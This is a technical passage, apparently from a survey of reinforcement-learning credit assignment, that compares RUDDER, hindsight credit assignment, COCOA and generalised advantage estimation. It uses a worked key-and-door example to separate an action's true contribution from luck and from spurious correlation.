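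RUDDER uses an LSTM because a network without memory has to estimate the expected return afresh from each state. The errors in these estimates vary from state to state, and every variation gives some step a false share. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay the same until something changes its memory, and the errors in two consecutive predictions are usually similar, so they largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

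### Which division is the right one?

Any division that preserves every episode's return also preserves the ranking of policies, and so the best policy, because a policy's expected return is an average over episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Return-equivalence is a weak requirement, since a procedure could meet it while assigning the whole reward to an irrelevant action such as waving.

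They therefore define an optimal redistribution, in which the expected sum of all the shares still to come is zero after every step. Nothing is delayed any more, because each step's share already includes everything that the step changed about the expected future. Their central theorem covers a process that pays only at the end, with no discount, and an agent with a fixed policy. The redistribution is optimal exactly when

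expected share of step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The proof equates two expressions for the expected return at a step t partway through an episode. The first is Q(sₜ, aₜ), because the environment has given no reward yet. The second is the sum of the shares up to step t, because the later shares have an expected sum of zero. The shares up to step t therefore add up to Q(sₜ, aₜ), and those up to step t − 1 add up to Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The share of step t is the difference, Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

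A further theorem shows that an action's share, averaged over all the ways of reaching a state, is its action value minus an amount that depends only on the state. Subtracting that amount doesn't change the differences between actions in the state, so the new process has the same advantages as the old one. This helps learning because an agent can learn the advantages by averaging immediate rewards.

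When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an action value is a probability of success, and each share is the change in that probability. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same condition to a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text the model writes before its answer, and gives each segment of that text a share.

### Advantage plus luck

The formula compares two action values from different moments, and two things happen between them. The environment moves the agent to a new state, and then the agent acts. If we add and subtract the value of the new state, the two come apart:

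share = [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the action at step t, and the second is the luck of the transition just before it. With no reward along the way and no discount, Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) is the average of V over the states that could have come next, so the second bracket measures how much better the actual state was than average. The action at step t can't have influenced this luck, because the transition came first.

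Suppose we add a guard to the key episode. Once the agent has the key, its expected return is 0.4. The guard is then equally likely to leave, which raises the expected return to 0.6, or stay, which lowers it to 0.2. The agent waves, which has no effect. Waving gets a share of 0.2 in episodes where the guard left and −0.2 in episodes where the guard stayed. A mistake can also get a positive share. If the agent instead took an action with an action value of 0.5 after the guard left, that action's advantage would be −0.1 but its share would be +0.1.

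This luck does little harm in training, because it is the same for every action available in a state. For someone reading a single episode, though, a positive share may mean either that the agent chose well or that something good had just happened to it. Forecasting the return after each new state, before the agent acts, would separate the two.

### The key episode

The key episode has no chance events between its choices, so its shares contain no transition luck. The exact forecasts after the three choices are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so the shares are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, and the correction is 0.2.

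| Item | Share | Share with the starting value set apart | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected before any choice | none | 0.3 | none |
| Taking the key | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Waving | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening door A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Correction after the last step | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |

This clearly improves on eligibility traces. Waving gets exactly 0 in this one episode, without any averaging, and the lucky 0.2 has its own entry.

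The 0.4 for the key is misleading, however, because RUDDER's first share includes the 0.3 that the agent could expect before it did anything. An agent that left the key behind would get a first share of 0.2, which is positive even though leaving it is the worse choice, with an advantage of −0.1. The appendix to *RUDDER* also describes a general version in which the contributions start from a prediction made before any input. That version separates out the 0.3, so the share for taking the key equals its advantage of 0.1.

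A step's share also doesn't depend on what happens later in the episode. The key gets 0.4 whether the agent then opens door A or door B. If it opens B, the door's share is −0.4 and the total is 0. If it opens A but has bad luck, the three choices get the same shares as in our episode, and the correction is −0.8.

The shares also depend on the order of the choices. Suppose the agent chose the door first and then decided whether to pick up the key on the way. Choosing door A would raise the forecast from 0.3 to 0.5, and taking the key would raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. With the starting value set apart, the key would get 0.3 and the door 0.2, instead of 0.1 and 0.4. Both actions would still be needed for the reward, with the same probabilities of necessity. The later choice gets more credit because the earlier one has its full effect only in combination with it, and the forecast after the earlier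 choice still includes the chance that the later one won't follow.

How the correction is handled also affects how to interpret the shares. In some experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues spread it evenly over all the steps. In the key episode, this would add 0.067 to each step, so waving would no longer have a share of zero. After a failure at door A, waving would get −0.267 only because the door gave no reward.

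### Reading the predictor backwards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider three ways to divide up a predicted return. One uses differences of predictions, and the other two analyse the prediction for the complete episode. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a neutral baseline input to the real input and adds up how much each part of the input changes the output along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and works back through the layers of the network. It divides all of each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same.

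Both methods use later events in the episode to set the credit of an earlier step. The redistributed reward therefore depends on more than the latest two states and actions, and it appears random to the learner and has high variance. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer differences between consecutive predictions for this reason, and because errors in predicting the future largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

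An explanation, however, may need exactly the information that makes the training signal noisy. We can apply integrated gradients to the key episode by letting k be 1 if the agent takes the key and 0 if it leaves it, and d be 1 for door A and 0 for door B. The expected return is then

F = 0.2 − 0.2k + 0.8kd

With a baseline halfway between the options (k = d = 0.5), where F is 0.3, the key gets 0.2, waving gets 0 and door A gets 0.3. If the agent opens door B instead, the key gets 0 and the door gets −0.3. The key's credit now depends on whether the agent later used it, which a prefix forecast can't show. But these credits also depend on the baseline we chose and on the values of F at points such as k = 0.7, which can't occur in any episode. A trained network may give quite different values at those points.

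Arjona-Medina and colleagues also mention a simpler test, which sets one input to zero and records the change in the output. They warn that it misses redundant inputs, where either of two would have been enough to produce the output. The but-for test fails in the same way on Suzy and Billy, because either rock alone would have broken the bottle.

### Events that only go along with success

So far the forecasts have been exact, and the predictor has known how the agent behaves. Real predictors learn from records of episodes, and anything in the records that helps predict the return can receive a share, even if it had no effect on the return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a contribution as the "information gain" from an input about the final return.

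Suppose that half the recorded episodes come from experts and half from novices, and that the player has the key in every episode. Experts always wave, out of habit, and always open door A. Novices never wave and choose a door at random. The predictor's input doesn't identify the player, so before the wave it should predict 0.6, the average of the experts' 0.8 and the novices' 0.4. A wave shows that the player is an expert, which raises the forecast to 0.8. The forecast doesn't change when the expert then opens door A.

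| Step | Share, expert's episode | Share, novice's episode |
|---|---|---|
| Waving, or not waving | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Opening door A | 0 | +0.4 |

In the expert's episode, the useless wave gets a share of 0.2 and the door gets 0, even though there would have been no reward without the door. Every forecast is the correct average for the episodes the predictor was trained on, so more data would not change the result.

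RUDDER's theorem rules this case out by assuming a single policy that depends only on the state. In practice the network learns from a buffer that favours episodes with unusual returns and large prediction errors. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also suggest filling the buffer with human expert episodes, which is close to the example. Training can recover from the mistake, because an agent that starts to wave more often produces new episodes in which waving doesn't help, but someone explaining an old episode doesn't have those new episodes to correct the error.

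### How well it trained agents

Most of the evidence for RUDDER is about learning speed. In one artificial task, Trace-Back, the agent moves around a grid and only its first two moves matter. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. With 20 moves per episode, Q-learning with eligibility traces took about 187,000 episodes on average to solve the task. The best reward-shaping method, which adds extra rewards to guide the learner, took about 36,000. RUDDER took between 1,000 and 1,200, about as many as it needed when episodes had only six moves.

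The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and trained for 200 million frames with three random seeds. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23. The gains were largest in games with delayed rewards. In Bowling the final score rose from 56 to 192, and in Seaquest from 1,616 to 4,770. In Hero the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which they attributed to spurious redistributed rewards. They attributed the poor result in Double Dunk to explaining away, and the one in Qbert to overfitting to the first levels.

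These scores are weak evidence that the shares are right. The agents trained on a mix of the original and redistributed rewards, with more weight on the redistributed reward when the network's last prediction was accurate, so the original reward could make up for a bad division. A division can also speed up learning even if it moves reward only roughly to the right part of the episode. In Trace-Back, where the designers knew which moves mattered, fast learning does suggest that the reward went back to those moves. Among the Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues checked the shares by eye in two. They found reward on the actions that steered the ball towards the pins in Bowling, and on entering a room with treasure in Venture. Other researchers have used such shares as explanations, as a later section describes.

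### Other ways to divide a return

Least-squares decomposition does without the forecasts. It learns a reward r̂(s, a) for each state and action, and adjusts these rewards until their sum over an episode comes as close as possible to the return:

minimise the average of (G − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

A step's credit then depends only on its own state and action, so luck in the preceding transition can't change it from one episode to the next. But different divisions of the return can fit equally well. In the key episode, the fit is as good when door A gets 0.8 and taking the key gets 0 as when each gets 0.4. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, object that the approach ignores how the steps are connected over time.

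Randomised return decomposition fits the return with the rewards of a random selection of steps, which takes less compute in long episodes but is less accurate. It lies between the least-squares method, which uses every step, and a uniform division, which gives every step the same share of the return. If we select only one step and scale its reward up to stand for the whole episode, each state-action pair gets the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by the number of steps. Waving with the key in hand would then get 0.4/3 = 0.13, the same as taking the key, so this version loses the distinction we need between the two actions.

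Lin and colleagues' own method, Diaster, cuts an episode in two at a random point and learns rewards for the two parts that add up to the return. A step's credit is the reward for the episode through that step minus the reward for the episode before it. This resembles RUDDER, but the function for the first part only has to account for what that part contributed. A second network then averages the credits over all the histories that lead to the same state, so the final credits describe a typical visit to a state, not one particular episode. Diaster learned faster than earlier decomposition methods on simulated robot and maze tasks that gave a reward only at the end.

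Synthetic Returns predicts each reward as a baseline for the current state plus a sum of contributions from all earlier states, with the sum multiplied by a gate that depends on the current state. The agent then gets a state's learned contribution as an extra reward for reaching it. If the state at the door doesn't show whether the agent has the key, the baseline for door A settles at 0.2 and the key's gated contribution at 0.6, which is the key's average effect at the door the agent opened. The contribution of waving is 0. If the state does show the key, the baseline can predict the reward by itself and the contribution of taking the key may vanish, as in explaining away. The method also learns from correlations, so it could still assign a contribution to the experts' wave.

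Attention-based credit uses the agent's own memory. In temporal value transport, an agent stores its experiences and retrieves some of them when it acts. If it recalls picking up the key while it stands at the door, the method adds the value expected at the door to the reward for the pick-up. Waving gets nothing unless the agent recalls it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that the method doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because it adds this reward without subtracting it elsewhere. The method shows which memories the agent retrieved, but an agent can retrieve a memory that makes no difference to the reward, and it can depend on a step that it never recalls, such as one that opened a gate out of its sight.

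Graph-based methods first work out which events lead to which, and then move reward along the links. Corcoll and colleagues do this in stages. If an event that helps to explain the reward has an explanation of its own, part of its reward moves further back and the rest stays where it is, so the total doesn't change. With a correct graph of the key episode, waving gets nothing, because no link leads from it to the reward.

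A graph learned from records could predict well and still be wrong. In the records of experts and novices, agents who open door A succeed equally often whether or not they wave, so a method that compared those cases could rule out a direct effect of waving on the reward. But the records would not show whether waving makes an agent choose door A or whether experts just do both. An experimenter could find out by making some novices wave.

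## Does hindsight credit assignment measure how much an action mattered?

RUDDER gives the key the same share of credit whichever door the agent opens afterwards, because it calculates each share before the rest of the episode happens. Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, assigns credit once the outcome is known. It reverses what a value function does by starting from the outcome and estimating how relevant an action was.

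Hindsight credit assignment uses the hindsight distribution, which is the probability that the agent took an action, given the state it was in and what happened later. If the action made no difference to the outcome, knowing the outcome doesn't help us guess the action, so its hindsight probability equals its probability under the policy. If the action made the outcome more likely, its hindsight probability is higher than its probability under the policy.

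### The two credit formulas

There is one hindsight distribution for future states and another for returns. The state-conditional distribution is

hₖ(a | s, s′) = P(aₜ = a | sₜ = s, sₜ₊ₖ = s′)

which is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it was in state s′ k steps later. Bayes' rule gives

hₖ(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) = P(sₜ₊ₖ = s′ | s, a) / P(sₜ₊ₖ = s′ | s)

The right-hand side is the probability that the agent reaches s′ after taking a, divided by the probability that it reaches s′ when it follows its policy. A ratio of 2 means that taking a doubles the chance of reaching s′, and a ratio of 1 means that it leaves the chance unchanged.

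An action value is normally an average over the episodes in which the agent took the action. With this ratio we can use every episode that passes through s, because multiplying each later reward by the ratio corrects for how much more or less often a would have led to that state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Σₖ γᵏ × hₖ(a | s, sₜ₊ₖ)/π(a | s) × rₜ₊ₖ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum starts at k = 1. To get the advantage, we subtract 1 from the ratio and subtract the policy's average immediate reward from r(s, a). Any later reward with a ratio of 1 then contributes nothing. We can also use a single episode to assign credit to every action available in s, including the ones the agent didn't take.

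The return-conditional distribution, h(a | s, z), is the probability that the agent took a in s, given that the return from there was z. Bayes' rule now gives

π(a | s) / h(a | s, z) = P(z | s) / P(z | s, a)

We can use this ratio to compute the value of the state from only those episodes in which the agent took a:

V(s) = Σ_z z P(z | s) = Σ_z z P(z | s, a) × P(z | s)/P(z | s, a) = E[Gₜ × π(a | s)/h(a | s, Gₜ) | s, a]

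Subtracting this from Q(s, a), which is the average of Gₜ over the same episodes, gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = E[(1 − π(a | s)/h(a | s, Gₜ)) × Gₜ | s, a]

The quantity inside the average is the action's credit from one episode, and the part in brackets is the credit factor. This factor is 0 if the policy's other actions produce that return just as often, positive if a made the return more likely, and negative if a made it less likely.

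### The key episode

The agent has a 0.3 chance of the reward at the start and a 0.4 chance with the key. It therefore took the key in 0.5 × 0.4/0.3 = 2/3 of the episodes that end with a reward. The credit for taking the key is 1 − 0.5/(2/3) = 0.25.

Once the agent has the key, it waves in half of the rewarded episodes, the same fraction as under the policy, so waving gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0. It chooses door A in all of the rewarded episodes but only half the time under the policy, so door A gets 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5.

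| Step | Probability under the policy | Probability in hindsight | Credit | Chance of the reward after the step | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Waving | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Opening door A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The average credits equal the three actions' advantages. Waving gets exactly 0, as it did with RUDDER. The credits don't have to add up to the return, and here they add up to 0.75.

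The formula fails for door B. An agent that has the key and opens door B always gets a return of 0, so the action's credit is always 0, but its advantage is −0.4. Harutyunyan and colleagues rule this case out by requiring that every return that can occur from the state can also occur after the action. A learner that ignored this condition would shift the policy towards door A by only half as much as it should.

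Multiplying by the return causes another problem for explanation. Every step of an episode with a return of 0 gets 0 credit, so failures in the key example go unexplained. If the reward were instead 0 for success and −1 for failure, the advantages would stay the same, but every step of our successful episode would get 0 credit. Someone who wants to explain an outcome should therefore use the credit factor without multiplying it by the return.

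### A lower bound on the probability of necessity

With two actions, a and a′, the chance of a return z is a weighted average:

P(z | s) = π(a | s) P(z | s, a) + π(a′ | s) P(z | s, a′)

Dividing by P(z | s, a) gives the ratio π(a | s)/h(a | s, z). We subtract that from 1 and use the fact that the two action probabilities add up to 1:

credit factor = π(a′ | s) × [1 − P(z | s, a′)/P(z | s, a)]

The part in square brackets is the excess risk ratio, the share of the outcome's probability after a that would disappear if the agent took a′ instead. When the ratio is positive and nothing influences both the action and the outcome, it is Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity. The credit factor is this ratio multiplied by a probability, so it can't be higher and is also a lower bound. When the ratio is negative, the factor is below 0 and still a lower bound, because no probability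 is below 0.

Harutyunyan and colleagues don't discuss the probability of necessity, but this result follows from their formula. It is the closest formal link between a credit signal and causal responsibility. Eligibility traces and RUDDER's shares have no similar link, and both could give waving positive credit although it was never necessary. With more than two actions, the bound still holds if the alternative to a is drawn at random from the other actions, in proportion to the policy's probabilities for them.

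| Step | Credit factor | Excess risk ratio | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Waving | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening door A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The bound is guaranteed only when there is no confounding. In the records of experts and novices, half the players wave, and a reward follows in 80% of the episodes with a wave and 40% of those without. The hindsight probability of a wave after a reward is 2/3, so waving gets a credit factor of 0.25 even though it had no effect on the reward. This problem doesn't arise when all the episodes come from a single policy that depends only on the recorded state.

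Even without confounding, the bound can be very loose, because the credit factor depends on how likely the agent was to do something else. Suppose the agent takes the key 99% of the time. The credit factor for taking it falls to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, even though the key is just as necessary as before. This is fine for training, because a choice the agent already makes almost every time has little room to improve. But it is misleading as an explanation, because a well-trained agent would get almost no credit for the actions it takes most reliably. Dividing the credit factor by the total probability of the other actions removes this effect and gives back the excess risk ratio.

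### Later choices still count as chance

The excess risk ratio for the key is 0.5, while its probability of necessity is at least 0.75. They differ because the ratio averages over both doors, but in our episode the agent opened door A.

The credit factor allows later decisions to change, so Harutyunyan and colleagues go too far in describing it as an action's impact when future decisions and the randomness of the environment stay unchanged. If the choice of door stayed unchanged, the comparison would be between 0.8 and 0.2. We can make that comparison by conditioning on the door as well as the reward. Of the episodes in which the agent opens door A and gets the reward, 80% include the key, so the factor rises to 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.75, the exact lower limit.

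The same averaging can give a step the wrong sign. Suppose the agent takes the key, opens door B and gets no reward. Failures are less common with the key (0.6) than overall (0.7), so the key's credit factor for the failure is 1 − 0.7/0.6 = −0.17, which seems to mean that taking the key worked against the failure. But without the key, door B would have given a reward one time in five, so there is a 0.2 probability that taking the key was necessary for the failure in this episode.

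Conditioning on the door is safe here because the agent chooses it by a coin flip, whatever it did about the key. In general, conditioning on later events can give a wrong estimate of an action's effect if the action influences those events. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses this problem in terms of what would have happened under a different action with everything else the same.

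### Learning the hindsight distribution

Outside toy problems, a network has to learn the hindsight distribution. This network is usually a classifier trained to predict which action the agent took, given the state and a later outcome.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs of each and comparing the results with ordinary policy-gradient learners:

- In Shortcut, each step along a chain of states costs 1 and reaching the end earns 1, but the agent can jump to the end from any state. State-conditional credit moved the policy towards the jump faster. It also gave more accurate estimates of the jump's advantage when the policy rarely jumped, because episodes that reached the end the long way counted as evidence for the jump too.
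- In Delayed Effect, only the first action matters, and all the states between it and the final outcome look alike. A learner that relied on value forecasts in those states failed, and state-conditional credit succeeded. When the steps in between paid random rewards, the return-conditional version did no better than the baseline, because it had to learn the distribution of the noise.
- In Ambiguous Bandit, the agent makes one choice between two actions whose rewards overlap heavily. Both versions beat the baseline. When the agent couldn't see which state its action had led to, only the return-conditional version still did.

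Most of these tests measure learning speed. The comparison with the exact advantage in Shortcut checks the credits directly, but only as an average over 1,000 episodes.

Larger tasks proved much harder. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a straightforward deep-network version of hindsight credit assignment barely made progress on Atari games. One cause was that the policy couldn't learn until the hindsight classifier had learned something useful. They therefore built the policy into the classifier, which then only has to learn a correction to the policy's probabilities. Their full method, which also credits changes in the value forecast rather than raw rewards, beat a standard actor-critic (a learner that trains a policy and a critic together) on games such as BeamRider. For explanation, building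 in the policy has the advantage that an untrained classifier gives every action a credit near 0 instead of a random number, but readers can't tell a step that didn't matter from one the classifier hasn't learned about.

Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, attributed much of the difficulty to the changing policy. The hindsight distribution depends on the policy, so it shifts with every update, and the classifier's estimate of it tends to be out of date. When he supplied the exact distribution, hindsight credit significantly outperformed the baseline on all his tasks. Training the classifier on episodes from a different policy could make the classifier worse. Explaining a finished agent is easier because its policy no longer changes, but it requires plenty of episodes from that same policy.

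### A repair that helps training and hurts the explanation

The return-conditional credit divides one probability by another, and the ratio becomes very large when the hindsight probability is small. *Hindsight-DICE* replaces the division with a network that learns the ratio more directly. The network's output lies between 0 and 1 by default, and the method multiplies it by the predicted probability of the return. The tests covered grid worlds, Lunar Lander and four simulated robots, with all rewards delayed to the end of the episode. Hindsight-DICE usually learned faster and reached higher scores than direct division or plain PPO, but it did only about as well as PPO on two of the robots, Swimmer and Walker. Each result averages only three runs.

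The published ratios for one position in a grid world make it possible to work out what this does to the credits. Going left from there leads into a fire, which costs 100, and going right leads to a diamond. For an episode with a return of −100, the credits are as follows:

| Action | Policy | Hindsight | Ratio by division | Credit | Repaired ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into the fire | 0.002 | 0.349 | 0.006 | −99 | 0.139 | −86 |
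| Right, to the diamond | 0.845 | 0.210 | 4.019 | +302 | 0.139 | −86 |

Direct division gives an enormous number, but it correctly assigns blame to the step into the fire and not to the step towards the diamond. The repaired version assigns equal blame to both. A credit factor is negative only when the ratio is above 1, so a method that keeps ratios between 0 and 1 can never show that an action made the outcome less likely. Clipping the ratios to that range is a simpler fix with the same limitation.

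Even the direct ratios may be poorly estimated. Averaged over all returns, the hindsight probability of an action must equal its probability under the policy. At this position the policy goes left 0.2% of the time, but the classifier estimates a 16% chance that the agent went left given a return of 69. Both can be right only if at most about 1% of episodes have that return. Anyone who wants to use hindsight credits as explanations can run this check.

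*Hindsight-DICE* also warns that its method will probably work poorly when returns are only 0 or 1, because the classifier then gets too little variety. The key example has such returns, as does any task scored only as success or failure.

### Future states that reveal the action

State-conditional credit has a different weakness, since it can credit an irrelevant action that a later state records. Suppose the state at the door records whether the agent has the key and whether it waved. If the agent waved, the hindsight probability of waving given that state is 1, so waving gets 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, the same credit as taking the key. Waving made that state more likely but had no effect on the reward.

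Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, state-conditional credit becomes the simplest policy-gradient method, which gives every action the full reward that follows it. They illustrate the problem with a musician. A small change in finger position changes the pitch of a violin but not of a keyboard, as long as the finger hits the right key. Credit for reaching an exact finger position would be high on both instruments.

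Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward instead of the state. Its contribution coefficient is

w(s, a, u) = P(a | s, u)/π(a | s) − 1

where u is a rewarding outcome, either the reward's value or learned features of the object that produced it. In the key episode the coefficient is 1/3 for taking the key and 0 for waving, even if the state records the wave.

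Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a longer task similar to the key episode. The agent can pick up a key at the first step, then collects apples with varying rewards, and finally opens a door to a treasure if it has the key. With 100 steps between key and door, and exact coefficients in place of learned ones, COCOA solved the task almost immediately. The older hindsight methods barely beat the simplest policy gradient. The state-conditional version credited the choice about the key with the reward from every apple, because every later state included whether the agent had the key. The return-conditional version was biased even with an exact hindsight distribution. When networks learned the coefficients, COCOA still learned faster than the alternatives.

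The result depends on the rewards being easy to tell apart. When the treasure had the same value as one of the apples, the version that used only reward values did noticeably worse, while the version with learned features still did well. Meulemans and colleagues also warn that if every state has its own reward value, the state can be identified from the reward and the original problem returns. Grouping similar rewards helps but introduces some bias.

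Meulemans and colleagues say the coefficients correspond to interventions, meaning that they compare what usually follows one action with what usually follows another. Despite the method's name, they are not counterfactual in the sense of the but-for test, because they don't hold the episode's chance events fixed. The key's coefficient, for example, still averages over both doors. Meulemans and colleagues leave true counterfactuals to future work.

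COCOA also gives an action full credit for any reward that arrives in the same step, which it doesn't do for later rewards. If the reward in the key episode arrived while the agent was waving, the wave would get full credit. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*. In their umbrella task, only the first of 50 actions has any effect, and it determines whether the final reward is 0.02 or −0.02. Every step before the end gives a random reward of −0.08 or 0.12. COCOA learned slowly even with the exact hindsight distribution, because it kept crediting actions with these random rewards. Their version applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards too, so an irrelevant action gets no credit. This also corrects the credit for door B in the key episode. If we subtract 1 from the ratio, door B gets −1 whenever an agent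 with the key is rewarded, which averages to its advantage of −0.4.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested when hindsight helps. In a game where the agent must catch a falling fruit but can move only during the first few steps, their method did well with large random rewards along the way, while a standard actor-critic failed almost entirely. With smaller random rewards, the actor-critic did better at nearly every delay. The actor-critic also did far better than all the hindsight methods on Lunar Lander. The reward there combines speed, tilt and contact with the ground, and they suspect this makes it hard for the hindsight model to identify which action was responsible. If so, its credits would also be unreliable explanations of a landing.

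## Can advantages tell good decisions from bad ones and from luck?

An action's hindsight credit depends on how the episode ended, but its advantage does not, because an advantage compares average returns over every way the episode could continue. In the key episode, the advantages are 0.1 for taking the key, 0 for waving and 0.4 for opening door A, and they would be the same if door A had given no reward.

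These are the true advantages. Training logs contain a learner's estimates of them, usually made from one episode at a time. These estimates do change with the outcome and can be far from the true advantages.

### Estimating an advantage from one episode

The simplest estimate of the advantage is the TD error, δₜ. If the critic is exact, the reward plus the next forecast averages to the action value, so the average TD error is the advantage. At door A, the error is 0.6 when the reward comes and −0.4 when it doesn't. The average is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.4, but no single episode gives that value.

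An inaccurate critic makes the TD error wrong on average as well. A learner can depend less on its critic by adding up the next k errors:

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV̂(sₜ₊ₖ) − V̂(sₜ)

The forecasts in between cancel. This leaves k actual rewards, one forecast for everything after them, and the forecast for the starting state, which we subtract. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average these estimates over all values of k, with weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹ on the k-step one. The average simplifies because δₜ appears in every k-step estimate, with weights that add up to 1, while δₜ₊₁ appears in all but the first, with weights that add up to λ. Each later error loses another factor of λ:

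Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This is generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Eligibility traces compute the same sum, so with an exact critic and λ = 0.9 the estimates for the key episode are the trace credits from before, in which waving looks almost as good as the other two steps. Other values of λ give other errors:

| λ | Taking the key | Waving | Opening door A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
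| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.586 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| True advantage | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The estimate for waving is λ times the TD error at the door, which is 0.6. Of that error, 0.4 is the advantage of opening door A and 0.2 is luck, so two-thirds of the false credit comes from a good decision the agent made later. For any λ between about 0.21 and 0.79, waving ranks above taking the key.

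Setting λ to 0 seems to solve most of the problem here only because the critic is exact. If the critic overrated the state after the wave, at 0.5 instead of 0.4, then with λ = 0 waving would get an advantage of 0.1 and the door would get 0.5. With λ = 1, waving would still get 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because the only critic estimate this advantage uses is the one for the state in which the agent waved.

Schulman and colleagues show that λ = 1 gives a noisy policy gradient that is unbiased however bad the critic is, apart from any bias due to discounting. Setting λ = 0 usually gives much less noise, but any error in the critic biases the gradient. They consider bias the worse problem in training because it can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data, whereas noise averages out. Someone explaining a single episode can't average out the noise, so a low λ and the best available critic make more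 sense.

Discounting also distorts advantages. Schulman and colleagues use it to reduce noise in tasks where the real goal is the undiscounted sum of rewards. With γ = 0.99, an action's effect on a reward 500 steps later shrinks to 0.7% of its size. Li and colleagues object that advantages assign credit by closeness in time to the reward. This is true of GAE and of discounted advantages, but the undiscounted true advantage of taking the key stays 0.1 no matter how many times the agent waves on the way to the door.

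### Separating skill from luck

If we add up the TD errors of a whole episode with an exact critic and no discount, the forecasts cancel and the sum is the return minus the value of the first state. We can also split each error in two:

δₜ = [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The first bracket is the advantage. The second is luck, the amount by which the reward and the next state turned out better than the average for that action. Adding up over the episode gives

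return = V(s₀) + sum of the advantages + sum of the luck

With a discount, the terms for step t are multiplied by γᵗ. For the key episode, the sum is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, where the 0.2 is the luck at door A.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) introduces this identity with the example of two people who each pick lottery numbers, and one wins. The winning pick led to the prize, but it was no better than any other, so its advantage is 0 and the win is all luck. The paper treats chance as an imaginary second player, nature, who chooses the next state after each action, and defines luck as nature's advantage. This definition assumes that the state and action determine the reward, so we would have to treat "door A paid" and "door A didn't pay" as two different states. The formula above, which also covers chance in the reward itself, comes from *Direct Advantage Estimation for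 Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026).

The identity corrects the fault we found in RUDDER's shares. In the guard example, the 0.2 that RUDDER gave to the wave now counts as luck, and the wave gets 0 credit.

What counts as luck depends on the critic's inputs. Suppose that after the agent waves, a light comes on above door A if the door will give the reward, which happens four times in five. The agent still chooses a door by a coin flip. When the light is on, the agent's expected return is 0.5, so the light contributes 0.1 of luck, the advantage of opening door A is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and opening the door adds no luck. The total is still 1, but 0.1 has moved from luck to the advantage of opening the door, although the lock works as before.

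Real agents differ in this way too. Atari games are deterministic, except that experiments often randomly repeat the agent's previous action, so most of the apparent luck in them comes from missing information. In 2026 Pan and Schölkopf compared an agent that remembered the whole game with one that saw only the last four frames. In BattleZone, where a tank driver sees only part of the battlefield, the agent with memory was much less uncertain about what it would see next. In Pong, where almost everything is on the screen, the two did equally well. An enemy tank that appears from behind can therefore be bad luck for an agent without memory but a foreseeable result of its own moves for an agent with memory.

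### Good decisions that fail

The failed version of the key episode has the same three choices, but door A gives no reward. The advantages are still 0.1, 0 and 0.4, so the luck must be −0.8 for the total to be 0. None of the agent's choices was worse than its average behaviour, and the identity correctly attributes the failure to chance.

It is useful to compare the twin with an episode in which the agent takes the key, waves and then opens door B, where the failure was certain:

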